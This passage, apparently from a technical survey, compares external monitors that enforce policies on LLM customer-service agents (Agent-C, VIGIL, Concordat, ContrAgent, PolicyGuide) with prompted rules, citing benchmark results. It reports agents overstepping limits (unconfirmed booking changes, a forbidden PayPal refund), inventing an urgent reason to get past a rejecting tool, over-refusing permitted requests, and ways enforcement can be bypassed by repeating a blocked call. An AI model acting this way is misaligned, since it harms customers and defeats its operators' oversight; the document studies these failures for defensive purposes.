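The booking automaton doesn't record which change the customer agreed to, and the refund rule similarly doesn't distinguish one refund from another. If the company approves two refunds and pays one, "eventually p" disappears from the remaining formula, and the monitor no longer reports that the other customer is waiting.

Adding a state for each value is practical only when there are few possible values. For a rule about each customer's own approvals, software can instead run a separate copy of the monitor for each customer. Ferrando tested this approach with an agent that had approval to report on one incident but tried to report on another. Monitors that kept a separate state for each incident blocked the report, while a version that ignored the incident numbers allowed it.

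A fixed automaton can't compare arbitrary order numbers or amounts. Rules that need these comparisons require first-order logic, which adds variables and the phrases "for every" and "there is". The systems Agent-C and VIGIL let developers write such rules in a small language. Both systems then translate the rules for Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together.

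#### Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, introduce Agent-C, whose rules use five predicates:

| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Before | a call to one tool requires an earlier call to another |
| After | a call to one tool requires a later call to another |
| Seq | the trace must contain two calls in a given order |
| Forall | every call to a tool must meet a condition |
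| Exists | some call to a tool must meet a condition |

In the online shop of τ-bench, the agent must identify the customer before looking up an order. In first-order logic, the rule becomes:

> For every step t at which the agent looks up order o, there is an earlier step s at which it successfully identified a user, and that user owns o.

This expresses "the same customer", since identifying one person doesn't give the agent access to another person's order. The trace may not show who owns the order, so Agent-C looks up the owner in the shop's database through read-only functions that the developers supply. It does the same kind of lookup to check that a refund goes to the original payment method or a gift card.

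Before executing a call, Agent-C adds it to the recorded trace and uses the solver to check whether any continuation would satisfy all the rules. If one would, Agent-C executes the call. Otherwise, it discards the call and has the model generate another. Under the rule "after opening a file, close it", for example, an agent may open a file because it can still close the file later. If the agent tries to finish while the file is open, Agent-C ends the run with an error status.

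The Before predicate can't express a confirmation that lapses, because it checks only whether an earlier call took place, not whether anything has cancelled it since. A developer could work around this by storing the current confirmation in the database and having the rule check it there.

#### VIGIL

VIGIL's language includes a form for lapses: after event a, event c is forbidden until b happens. If the software records the customer's messages as events, two VIGIL rules can express the booking protocol:

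Every change needs an earlier yes that came after an identity check. After any change, or any message other than a yes, no further change may happen until the next yes.

VIGIL can also require two events to involve the same value. Li and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that processes video from a car's camera. The agent estimates how the camera moved and uses this estimate, M, to find moving objects. A rule requires the agent to validate M before using it, but the agent validates only the final output. Each call looks normal on its own, and the final output passes its format check.

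VIGIL detects the breach by turning the trace into a list of facts, including that step 5 used M. Because the trace is finite, "there is an earlier event that validated M" becomes a list of conditions joined by "or", one for each earlier event. None of them is true, so the facts contradict the rule. The solver returns the smallest set of conditions that causes the contradiction, which identifies step 5 as the call to block.

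VIGIL checks only the recorded events, whereas Agent-C also accounts for possible continuations. During a run, VIGIL's solver would therefore flag an unpaid refund as a violation even if the agent could still pay it, so VIGIL checks such obligations only after the run ends.

#### Arithmetic

Predicting what can still happen becomes much harder when rules contain arithmetic. Suppose a number must rise at every step and equal 2 at some point. If it goes from 0 to 3, no continuation can satisfy the rule. An automaton that treats "the number rose" and "the number is 2" as unrelated events would wrongly report that the rule can still be satisfied.

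No algorithm can always determine the verdict for rules of this kind. But Winkler and colleagues prove that progression always reaches a verdict if the rules only compare values with each other or with constants, as in "the refund is no larger than the approved amount". A rule that limits the running total of refunds falls outside that class because it adds values from different steps. Ordinary code can still keep the total and block a refund that would exceed the limit, because this doesn't require predicting future steps.

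### What grows with the length of the run

If the monitor is an automaton, its memory and its work per event do not depend on the length of the conversation, because it stores the result of the identity check instead of searching the conversation for it. A rule such as "approved within the last six steps" also needs a counter that stops at six.

In the worst case, progression doubles the size of the formula at each event. If the software simplifies the formulas enough, only finitely many different ones can occur, so they eventually repeat and the monitor can reuse earlier results. That number can still be huge for a complicated rule.

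Monitors that track data need more memory as the number of customers, orders or open refunds grows. If a company runs one copy of an automaton per case, the memory it needs is proportional to the number of open cases, but each copy stays the same size however long the conversation gets.

Agent-C and VIGIL give the solver the whole trace, which grows by at least one event with each call. Agent-C has the solver reuse results from earlier checks to save work. VIGIL took an average of 4.38 seconds per trace. A language model took 4.05 of those seconds to translate the written policy into rules, and the solver took 0.27.

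Li and colleagues report that VIGIL's total time stays stable as traces get longer. This is mainly because the language model receives a list of the tools, argument names and values in the run, and that list soon stops growing. The result is therefore weak evidence about the solver's speed on very long runs. A rule that requires one event before another may have to compare each event with all earlier ones, or about 500,000 pairs in a trace of 1,000 events.

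A monitor can enforce many rules without keeping the whole trace. For "no refund above the approved amount", it can store the latest approved amount for each order and compare it with the next refund. Checks this simple add little delay. In Ferrando's tests, eight monitors that returned an answer immediately added less than a millisecond to a tool call.

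## What a monitor still needs a language model for

A monitor can look up states in a table exactly, but it depends on two inexact steps. Before the first conversation, someone has to translate the company's policy into formal rules. Then, in every conversation, something has to decide whether a message such as "sure, whatever" counts as an explicit yes. Developers often use language models for both steps, so a sceptic can object that an external monitor only changes where the company has to trust a language model.

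How serious this is depends on how often models get these jobs wrong and whether anyone would notice. A company translates its policy once and can check the translation for weeks before it affects a customer. But the model recognises events during the conversation, usually with nobody checking.

### Translating the policy

Dantas and colleagues report the lowest figures for translation, which they call the bottleneck of the whole approach. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL had the right meaning. PDDL is a language for planning problems, not for rules about the order of events, so the percentages may not apply to LTL, but the same type of error probably occurs there. Models usually produce formally valid text, so software accepts a wrong translation without reporting an error, which gives the developer a false sense of security.

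Kamath and colleagues got better results with their system, Agent-C. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write its rules from the online shop's policy, then ran a Qwen3-8B agent under them. The agent conformed in every task and completed 42.11% of them, the same as under hand-written rules. Without any rules, it conformed in only 23% of tasks. The generated rules also contained unnecessary checks. However, the test covered only one policy and one agent, and all the customers were honest, so it could not reveal a missing rule against something that only a fraudster would try.

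*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) builds monitors automatically from written manuals and varies the model that translates the manuals into rules. The table shows how often two small agents passed all three attempts at a task under those rules. One manual covers office operations such as installing software, and the other is a version of the shop policy.

| Model that wrote the rules | Operations, Qwen3-8B | Operations, Llama 3.1 8B | Shop, Qwen3-8B | Shop, Llama 3.1 8B |
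|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 38% | 39% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet | 34% | 9% | 46% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 47% | 39% | 9% |

These scores also include mistakes that have nothing to do with translation, but only the rules differ within each column. Claude Sonnet's rules were by far the worst for operations but among the best for the shop. GPT-5.5 wrote the best rules for operations, but Llama did badly with the rules GPT-5.5 wrote for the shop. A developer can't assume a model that translated one policy well will translate the next one well.

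### Wrong rules that look right

People make these mistakes too. Anand and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even experts struggled with formal rules, including *Little Tricky Logic* (2023), which covers common misconceptions about LTL.

An example from Kamath and colleagues shows how translating a policy into a formal rule can lose part of it. The shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formal rule checks whether the payment method is the original one or has an identifier containing the text "gift_card". It omits the word "existing", so it would also accept a gift card that belongs to someone else. The shop's own software might still reject such a refund.

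In the other example, the policy lets the agent identify a customer by email address, or by name and postcode, but the printed rule for looking up orders mentions only the email search. On its own, that rule would lock out every customer who gave a name and postcode. Those customers would complain, so the company would hear about the mistake within a day. Customers wouldn't complain about a rule that is too permissive, so the gift card mistake could go unnoticed until someone exploited it.

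Rules can also forbid more than their author intended. Kamath and colleagues warn that chaining two "before" rules is stricter than requiring a sequence. For the booking protocol, a developer might require a yes from the customer before every change and an identity check before every yes. The second rule makes it a violation for the customer to say yes before the identity check, whereas under the protocol, an early yes just doesn't count.

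The word "between" can lead to a formula that a monitor can't enforce in time. Alamdari and colleagues list a standard formula for rules such as "no refund between the opening and the closing of a dispute". The formula applies only if the dispute eventually closes. If the agent requests a refund while the dispute is open, a monitor can't yet establish a violation, because the dispute might never close. It therefore allows the refund and reports the violation when the dispute closes, after the money has been paid out. The rule's author almost certainly meant "no refund while a dispute is open", which a monitor can enforce by blocking the refund.

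*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) avoids automatic translation by having developers write rules directly in terms of the agent's tools, their arguments and their results. This removes the difficulty of linking each word in the policy to an event in the software, which Elkoussy and Perez describe as a persistent problem in translating into LTL. But a person still has to interpret the policy, and can still leave out the word "existing".

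### Checking a translation

Anand and colleagues use example traces to check a language model's translation of the manual into rules. A second model writes the traces and marks each as compliant or not, and ordinary software compares these marks with the results of applying the rules. Where they differ, the translating model either revises the rules or disputes the mark, and a third model settles any remaining disagreements. The loop ends when all the marks and results match, or after a fixed number of rounds.

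Agreement among the three models is evidence that the rules are right but doesn't guarantee it, as Anand and colleagues acknowledge. All three read the same manual, so if they misread an ambiguous passage in the same way, the loop will end successfully with the wrong rule.

A person who knows what the company wants can catch such errors without reading any logic. Suppose two models have translated the booking protocol, and one has made the earlier mistake of putting "once v" in the wrong place. Among all traces of up to three events, the two formulas give different results only for y, v, w. Software can find that trace and present it to a manager as an ordinary question: "The customer agrees to a change and then passes the identity check. May the agent go ahead?" The manager's answer shows which formula is right.

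It also helps to keep each rule next to the sentence it came from. Anand and colleagues do this so that their monitor can quote the manual when it blocks a call, and a reviewer can use the same links to find sentences that have no rule. When the company corrects a rule, the correction applies to every later conversation. A mistake that the review misses likewise affects all of Guardian's million calls.

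### What the soundness theorem assumes

Even with a perfect translation, the monitor needs correct events. Alamdari and colleagues call a labelling function perfect if it reports every relevant event and never reports one that did not happen. They prove that their monitor is sound when given such labels, meaning that every final verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" is correct.

The proof uses progression, the method that rewrites the rule after each event. The rewritten rule is true of the remaining trace exactly when the previous version was true of the trace starting with that event. If the rule becomes "false", the trace violates the original rule no matter what happens later.

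A single wrong label breaks this chain. If the labelling function labels "yes, but not that one" as a yes, the monitor allows the change without flagging it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes the labels are correct.

For tool calls, the premise is easy to satisfy. Elkoussy and Perez record each step's tool name, arguments, result and position in the trace, all of which software can read exactly. The developer only has to choose which part of the record to check, for example to tell a completed booking from a failed attempt.

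Messages are much harder. The table applies the test from Sikaroudi's software, which looked for "yes", "yep" or "yeah", to some possible replies.

| Customer's reply | Passes the keyword test? | Agrees to the change? |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes please." | yes | yes |
| "Yes, but not that one." | yes | no |
| "Did I say yes to the bag fee?" | yes | no |
| "Yesterday you quoted me less." | yes, unless the test looks for whole words | no |
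| "Go ahead." | no | yes |

Accepting only the exact reply "yes" would avoid the three false acceptances, but it would also reject "Yes please". Even an exact "yes" would be ambiguous if the agent had asked, "Shall I rebook you, or would you rather wait?" Whether a reply is a confirmation depends on the question, so a labelling function for free text has to interpret the question as well as the reply.

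### How accurately models label events

Alamdari and colleagues measured how accurately six language models label individual statements about an agent's actions in three simulated environments. The table shows four of the models.

| Labelling model | Truck deliveries | Cooking game | Science experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
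| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

The researchers conclude that language models label events very effectively, which fits the last two columns better than the first. On truck deliveries, all six models scored between 77% and 79% despite enormous differences in ability, so the difficulty probably lies in the task. Some of the truck rules depend on whether a storage area is free or where the truck is, which a description of the current action doesn't include. To label these conditions correctly, a model has to remember what happened earlier.

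If so, the labelling function is tracking state again, and the monitor can't help with that. Developers can avoid this by defining events narrowly. For example, "the customer's latest message agrees to the proposed change" can be judged from that message and the one before it, whereas "the customer has a valid confirmation" depends on the whole conversation and should be left to the automaton.

A labelling function can also have high overall accuracy but perform poorly on rare events. If one message in fifty is a yes, a function that never detects a yes is 98% accurate. A developer needs to know separately how many real confirmations the function misses and how many other messages it wrongly labels as confirmations.

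Anand and colleagues tested how much the choice of labelling model matters. Their monitor uses a language model to turn the user's request into structured data and to give each free-text tool result one label from a short list, or none. The table shows how often two agents passed all three attempts at a task in a test domain called Sneaky Sasquatch.

| Labelling model | Qwen3-8B agent | Gemma 4 agent |
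|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for labelling | 68% | 60% |
| five open-weight models without such training | 2–7% | 5–9% |

Agents did much worse with a monitor that used the untrained models than with no monitor. Without a monitor, they passed five of five attempts, which is harder than passing three of three, on at least 33% and 23% of the tasks. The trained labeller has only 4 billion parameters and one of the untrained models has 27 billion, so size doesn't explain the difference. The trained labeller had learned from GPT-4.1's labels in other domains, so it may mainly have picked up the conventions of the task. On the shop policy, the choice of labelling model made little difference, and it is unclear why.

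Neither study measured how reliably a model recognises a customer's consent, which the booking protocol depends on most. Alamdari and colleagues used environments with no customers, and Anand and colleagues state that their monitor isn't suitable for tasks that involve talking to people.

The sceptic is right that a monitor moves the problem to recognising single events, but this seems to be easier than enforcing a whole protocol. Alamdari and colleagues also had language models judge complete logs for violations. Giving these judges the correct labels for every step did not reliably improve their verdicts, so their main difficulty was combining the events. Small models that only labelled events and left the rest to a monitor did better than the largest judges.

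### Which wrong labels matter

A small error rate still adds up. If a labelling function gets each event wrong with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong label in 100 events is

> 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Bringing this down to 1% would require an error rate of about one in 10,000. But a wrong label doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict. Its effect depends on the protocol, as the table shows for bookings.

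| What happened | What the monitor receives | Consequence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| the customer agrees | another message | the monitor blocks a permitted change | until the next recognised yes |
| the customer objects | a yes | the monitor may allow a forbidden change | until the next message or change |
| the identity check passes | nothing | the monitor blocks all changes | until the customer repeats the check |
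| the identity check fails | a passed check | a stranger can confirm changes | the rest of the conversation |

Wrongly labelling a message as a yes does harm only if the agent requests a change before the customer writes again. In a conversation with two changes, only two messages therefore matter, and the chance of misreading at least one of them is about 2%, not 63%. But these are also the messages that a labelling function is most likely to misread, because a customer may answer a request for confirmation with something ambiguous like "sure, whatever".

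The identity check is the opposite case. A false pass has more lasting consequences than an error on any other event in the booking protocol. But the check is also the clearest event to label, because a tool reports the result, so the labelling function should almost never get it wrong.

The table also suggests that a labelling function should not report a yes or an identity check when in doubt. If it sometimes misses one but never invents one, the monitor can't allow a forbidden change. This is because the states can be ranked by what they permit, from U up through V to C. Missing a yes or a check can only leave the monitor in a lower state than the true one, and no later event can lift it above the true state. This guarantee is weaker than the soundness theorem's, since the monitor will block some permitted changes, but it needs a much weaker premise. In other protocols, neither kind of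 error is safe. If every third change goes to audit, a missed change and an invented one both shift the count.

Auditors face a different problem because they read the log afterwards and block nothing. A monitor that stays in the violation state after one wrong label would miss any later violations. Alamdari and colleagues therefore offer a version that restarts from the original rule after each violation. For the booking protocol, restarting would also erase the record of the identity check, so the monitor would report every later change as a violation until the customer repeated the check.

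### Who reports the event

Sometimes the agent itself supplies the event that permits its action. One manual used by Anand and colleagues forbids business class on short flights unless there is an urgent reason. When the booking tool rejected a request because it gave no urgent reason, agents without a monitor often made one up and tried again. The monitor prevents this by accepting a reason only if it appears in the user's original request.

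Agent-C relies more on the agent to report confirmations. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, "action_confirmed", which records the user's approval in the trace so that the rules can require it before a change. But the agent decides when to call the tool, so it acts as its own labelling function. If it misreads "yes, but not that one" as a yes, it will record an approval and make the change, and the trace will still satisfy every rule. Perfect conformance therefore guarantees that an approval was recorded before each change, but not that the user gave it.

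A separate model that reads the customer's message would be a more reliable source. Its errors may still coincide with the agent's, especially if both are the same model, because both are likely to misread the same confusing messages. Multiplying two 1% error rates to get a joint rate of one in 10,000 would therefore be too optimistic.

### Events the monitor never receives

A labelling function can't label what the software doesn't record. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false statements by its chatbot, a case that Alamdari and colleagues cite as a warning. A monitor that checks only tool calls would have had nothing to block, because the false statements were in the chatbot's messages.

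Part of an event can be missing too. In one procedure from SOP-Bench, a benchmark for business procedures, agents look up a patient's details, such as whether the insurance is valid, and pass the results to a registration tool. Anand and colleagues found that the benchmark's scoring ignores the arguments of tool calls, and that its simulated registration tool returns the stored correct answer whatever the agent enters. The agent had registered the patient with details that didn't match the look-ups in 68% of the Qwen3-8B runs scored as successful, and in 48% of those for Llama 3.1. Some models' perfect scores on this procedure are therefore poor evidence that they followed it.

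Other people can also change the state while the agent works, although Kamath and colleagues assume that nothing else modifies the shop's data. A customer might phone the airline and withdraw consent while the chat is still open, or a member of staff might already have changed the booking. The monitor should therefore take its events from the booking system, which every channel updates, and not only from the agent's transcript. Someone also has to decide in advance which events to record, which Alamdari and colleagues list as a limitation of their method.

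### Asking for a clearer signal

When permission depends on what a customer says, a company can often avoid having to interpret their words. An app can display the proposed change and its price above a "Confirm" button. Pressing it sends the booking system an event with that change's identifier. No language model has to label this event, and the agent can't produce it. The event also records which change the customer approved, whereas state C doesn't. Delta's assistant already runs inside an app, and an agent on the phone could ask the caller to press a key.

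Forms do the same for other facts. If business class requires an urgent reason, the traveller can enter it in a field that the agent can read but not edit. A person may still have to judge whether the reason is good enough, but the monitor can verify that the traveller gave one.

In a plain text chat, the agent can ask again if the user's reply is unclear. The labelling function then needs a third answer, "unclear", which the monitor treats like any other message, so no change can go through. The second question should be narrower than the first, such as "Reply YES to move to the 9:40 flight for $60." Software can then accept only the word "yes", in any capitalization, and the earlier problem of context does not arise because the reply can have only one meaning.

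Extra steps take the customer time, so it makes sense to reserve them for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse. Too many requests may also teach people to press "Confirm" without reading, and a monitor can't distinguish a careless confirmation from a considered one.

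## Prompted agents and external enforcement compared

Several research groups have run the same agents with and without external enforcement. With enforcement, the agents broke fewer rules in nearly every trial, but some enforcement software also blocked permitted work. The results depend on whether the software checks a log after the run or intervenes during it, and on when it intervenes.

### Finding breaches in a log

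Alamdari and colleagues tested two ways of using language models to find rule violations in the same logs of agents delivering packages, cooking a meal or carrying out a science experiment. The agents' prompts contained rules about the order of events, which the agents sometimes broke. In the first method, a model acting as a judge read a whole log and the rules in plain English, then reported the violations it found. In the second, the model only labelled the events at each step, and a monitor built from LTL formulas identified the violations. The researchers compared the two methods by their F1 scores.

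The labelling models with a monitor scored highest in all three environments. Small labellers matched or beat the largest judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which costs far more to run. This held even for truck deliveries, where only about 78% of the labels were correct. The judges missed real violations and reported false ones, and giving them correct labels did not reliably help.

The comparison favours the monitor in one respect, because the researchers took the correct answers from their own monitor, supplied with perfect labels. Their method could therefore lose points only through wrong labels, while a judge could also lose them by reading an English rule differently from its formula. This probably does not explain most of the difference. When the researchers gave models seven kinds of rule in loose English, in precise English, and in precise English with the formula attached, no version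 reliably led to better verdicts. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better.

Model judges are more competitive when a violation depends on what a text means. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) tested a monitor called ContrAgent on R-Judge, a collection of 571 records of agents behaving safely or unsafely. ContrAgent, whose rules were based on the benchmark's own list of risks, had an F1 score of 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for humans. AgentAuditor, a model judge that looks up similar earlier cases, scored higher than ContrAgent. Most of the unsafe records that ContrAgent missed were about the content of messages, which its rules could not check.

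Even an exact audit can mislead if it treats all rules as equally important. Xiao and colleagues also checked 4,464 customer service runs from τ²-bench against 37 rules. Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, solved 25% to 60% of the tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but never without breaking a rule in at least one attempt. Almost every successful run broke the same rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Excluding that rule from the audit raised the share of tasks with four successful and compliant attempts from zero to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

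### Withholding the tool

An audit comes too late to prevent an unwanted booking. At each turn, before the model chooses a tool, Sikaroudi's library Concordat works out the protocol state and offers only the tools allowed in that state. Under the airline's policy, the tools that change bookings appear only after the customer says yes. If the model calls a hidden tool anyway, it receives an error message and the booking doesn't change.

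A changing list of tools can confuse a model. In the first live run, the model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on the list. Sikaroudi then added an explanation to the prompt and made every tool result end with a list of the actions currently allowed.

The trial used the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. The standard agent had the policy in its prompt and access to every tool. Running on Claude Haiku 5.5 with cooperative customers, it never broke the confirmation rule, and it and the Concordat agent each solved 44 tasks. There were also no breaches in a partial run of 20 tasks with Claude Opus 5.5.

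Sikaroudi then made the simulated customers impatient. When the agent first asked them to confirm a change, they answered with something like "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking". They said yes only if the agent asked again, so an agent could complete every task by asking twice.

| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
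| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| gpt-4.1 | standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

Neither difference in task success is statistically significant, but the trial is small, and the Haiku result is compatible with anything from a slight gain to a loss of about 12 percentage points.

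The standard agent broke the rule in some of its successes. In the first of three Haiku runs, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full reward because the database ended up as expected. If the same share held in all three runs, about 94 of the standard agent's 112 successes had no unconfirmed changes, fewer than the Concordat agent's 105.

Some breaches caused harm. In one case with gpt-4.1, a customer asked to downgrade a family's flights and then refused to confirm. The standard agent created a booking the customer had not requested. The Concordat agent explained that it needed a clear yes, asked again and made only the correct change.

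A company that tested its agent only on cooperative customers would have missed this problem. Even when customers apply no pressure, 50 tasks without a breach are compatible with a true breach rate of up to about 6%.

### Blocking the call

ContrAgent leaves every tool visible, and its monitor checks each call before the tool runs. If a call would break a rule, the monitor blocks it and returns a message that names the rule and, where possible, the missing step. For example, the message may tell the agent to check the refund policy before issuing a refund.

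Xiao and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks from each of the seven customer service domains in SOPBench.

| Arrangement | Permitted requests completed | Forbidden requests stopped | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent without the rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| rules in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

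With the rules in its prompt, the agent stopped nearly all forbidden requests but also refused many permitted ones. The share of permitted requests it completed fell from 87% when one or two rules applied to 18% when ten or more did. With ContrAgent, the agent completed at least 77% of permitted requests however many rules applied.

The monitor also depended less on the model's quality. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompted agent stopped only 45% of forbidden requests, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%. But a monitor can't make an agent more capable, and the share of permitted requests completed under ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68% with the weaker model.

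A typical company should expect a smaller advantage than Xiao and colleagues found, because they built their rules from SOPBench's structured procedures and so avoided most of the difficulty of interpreting a policy. Two of the three authors also belong to Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent. A better prompt can also narrow the gap. Yu and colleagues got DeepSeek-V4-Flash to pass 88.2% of SOPBench cases without a monitor by reorganising the rules. They tested a different model and more cases, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

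ContrAgent's rules were also incomplete. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models, the monitor flagged about 75% of them. Correcting the most influential label raised this to just 75.4%, so no rule covered most of the remaining violations. It is unclear why the same rules did so much better in the live trial. In the replay, the monitor wrongly flagged under 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models.

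### Regenerating the call

Agent-C, the system by Kamath and colleagues, acts while the model is writing a tool call. It has an open-weight model generate the tool's name and then its arguments, and a solver checks the call against the rules. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C deletes it, makes the same choice less likely, and lets the model continue from the point before the call.

Commercial providers don't reveal the token probabilities that this method needs, so with Claude or GPT-5, Agent-C discards the whole response and prompts the model again. In either case, the agent receives an error message if it produces no legal call within a fixed number of attempts.

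Qwen3-8B completed 42% of the shop tasks with the finer control and 37% with repeated prompting. The finer control also wasted fewer tokens, about 18 per run instead of 257.

The next table shows results for two commercial models from 2025, both tested with ordinary customers. Utility is the share of tasks an agent completes without breaking a rule.

| Model and domain | Conformance alone | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility alone | Utility with Agent-C |
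|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Kamath and colleagues report that, across both domains, utility rose with enforcement from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. This doesn't show that the agents completed more tasks, because an unrestricted agent gets no credit for a task it completes by breaking a rule. In the airline domain, Claude broke a rule in 30% of its runs, but preventing those breaches raised utility by only 1.5 points, so most of those runs evidently didn't become successes.

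Dishonest customers led to many more breaches. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 scenarios per domain in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. In the shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in only 4 of the 17 and carried out the harmful request in 5. One customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal and threatened to complain. Claude tried to issue it, although the prompt contained the rule against this. With Agent-C, neither model carried out any of the harmful requests.

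### Warning the agent and letting it retry

Enforcement can also leave the final decision to the agent. Elkoussy and Perez compared two responses to illegal calls in procedures requiring 2 to 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools. In the first, the software blocks the call and explains the problem, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it exactly. In the second, the software ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

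Each of seven models ran 360 times per arrangement. The scores are the weighted share of checks that a run satisfied, with most of the weight on the number and order of calls. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean 90% of runs were free of violations.

| Model | No enforcement | Warning | Ending the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
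| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings helped five models, most of all DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They slightly lowered the scores of the two that had done best without enforcement, perhaps because those models had few mistakes to correct and the interruptions distracted them. When enforcement ended the run instead, three models did worse than they had without enforcement, because the agent could no longer make the remaining calls or recover from its mistake.

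The agents rarely retried a blocked call, so a warning was usually enough to change their behaviour. But an airline couldn't use this method to guarantee confirmations, because a blocked call goes through on the second attempt. The warnings also improved the final answers by only 1.9 percentage points on average.

### Replacing the output before a breach

Alamdari and colleagues tried to act earlier still, before the agent proposes an illegal step. At each step, their software samples several possible continuations and estimates how likely the agent is to break a rule within the next three steps. If the risk is too high, the software does one of three things:

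- It generates five alternative outputs and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds a reminder to the prompt, in plain English, of what the endangered rule still requires.
- It gives the step to a copy of the model whose prompt contains the rules but not the task.

At least one of these methods reduced violations for every combination of model and environment, without significantly lowering the agents' task performance. The best method varied, so a developer would have to try all three. None of them guarantees compliance, because the samples may miss a coming violation and the replacement output may also break a rule. The researchers also avoided models so capable that they rarely broke rules, which left more room for improvement than a stronger model would.

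### Guiding a procedure from outside

Some procedures contain no call that software could block. A telecom company may require its agent to diagnose a fault, tell the customer to change a setting on their phone, and then verify that this worked. Because the customer changes the setting, the agent can skip the diagnosis without making an illegal call. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) prove in *POLICYGUIDE* that a check tied to certain actions can keep a procedure valid only if every possible first mistake is one of those actions.

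PolicyGuide uses a second model as a guide. Whenever the customer writes, the guide reads the conversation and works out how far each request has progressed through a chart of the company's procedures. It then reports the missing step to the agent. Ordinary software stores the position in the chart between turns.

With PolicyGuide, GPT-5.4 solved 61% of the telecom tasks in τ²-bench in all four attempts, up from 19% without it. Kang and colleagues also tested whether the benefit comes from the chart or from the separate guide. The table shows the share of tasks solved in all four attempts, with smaller sets of 40 tasks for the shop and telecom domains.

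| Arrangement | Airline | Shop | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent alone | 46.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| chart in the agent's own prompt | 48.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| separate guide with the original policy text | 52.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| separate guide with the chart | 62.0% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

The agent and the guide use the same model and the same chart, so comparing them is the most direct comparison of native and external enforcement. Putting the chart in the agent's prompt did not help it make more of the permitted changes in any domain, and it made the overall result much worse in the shop domain. The guide used the chart more effectively, probably because it doesn't have to satisfy a customer and the software keeps track of its place in the chart.

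A model that guides another model can still be wrong. In the telecom domain, the guided agent solved the task with every required step in the right order in only 56% of attempts, up from 17.5% without a guide. PolicyGuide blocks an unauthorised change only once per customer message, so an agent that ignores the correction and immediately repeats the call can still make the change.

### What a count of zero means

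The zeros for Concordat and the 100% conformance for Agent-C follow largely from how the researchers set up their tests. If software blocks every change that doesn't follow a "yes", researchers counting such changes will find one only if the software has a bug, as Sikaroudi acknowledges. The informative results are how often the unrestricted agent broke the rule and how much work the restricted agent still completed.

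To check the first of these, Sikaroudi read the customer message that preceded each of 49 flagged changes. In two cases the customer had said "go ahead". In the other 47 the customer had pushed back or confirmed nothing, so most of the flagged changes were real breaches.

A slightly different definition of confirmation can also raise the number of unconfirmed changes above zero. In an earlier run with cooperative customers, Concordat accepted "proceed" and "go ahead" as confirmations. When Sikaroudi rescored that run with the stricter test, one of the Concordat agent's changes counted as unconfirmed.

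Agent-C's perfect score also doesn't rule out invented approvals, because the agent records the approvals itself. PolicyGuide's order checks are more independent, because two of the paper's authors separately wrote down the required order of steps from the company's policy and its support manual, then compared their versions. PolicyGuide scored only 56% on this test, but that is better evidence about the system than a perfect score by its own definition would be. Concordat could be tested in a similar way by having people who have never seen its keyword list read the conversations and decide whether each customer agreed.

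### What enforcement costs

The most visible drawback of external enforcement is that it can block permitted work. On SOPBench, having a second model judge each call cut the share of permitted requests completed from 91% to 24%. Kamath and colleagues found a similar problem with DynaGuard, a model trained to judge compliance. It raised the conformance of a Qwen3-32B shop agent from 38% to 77% but lowered the agent's utility from 26% to 10%.

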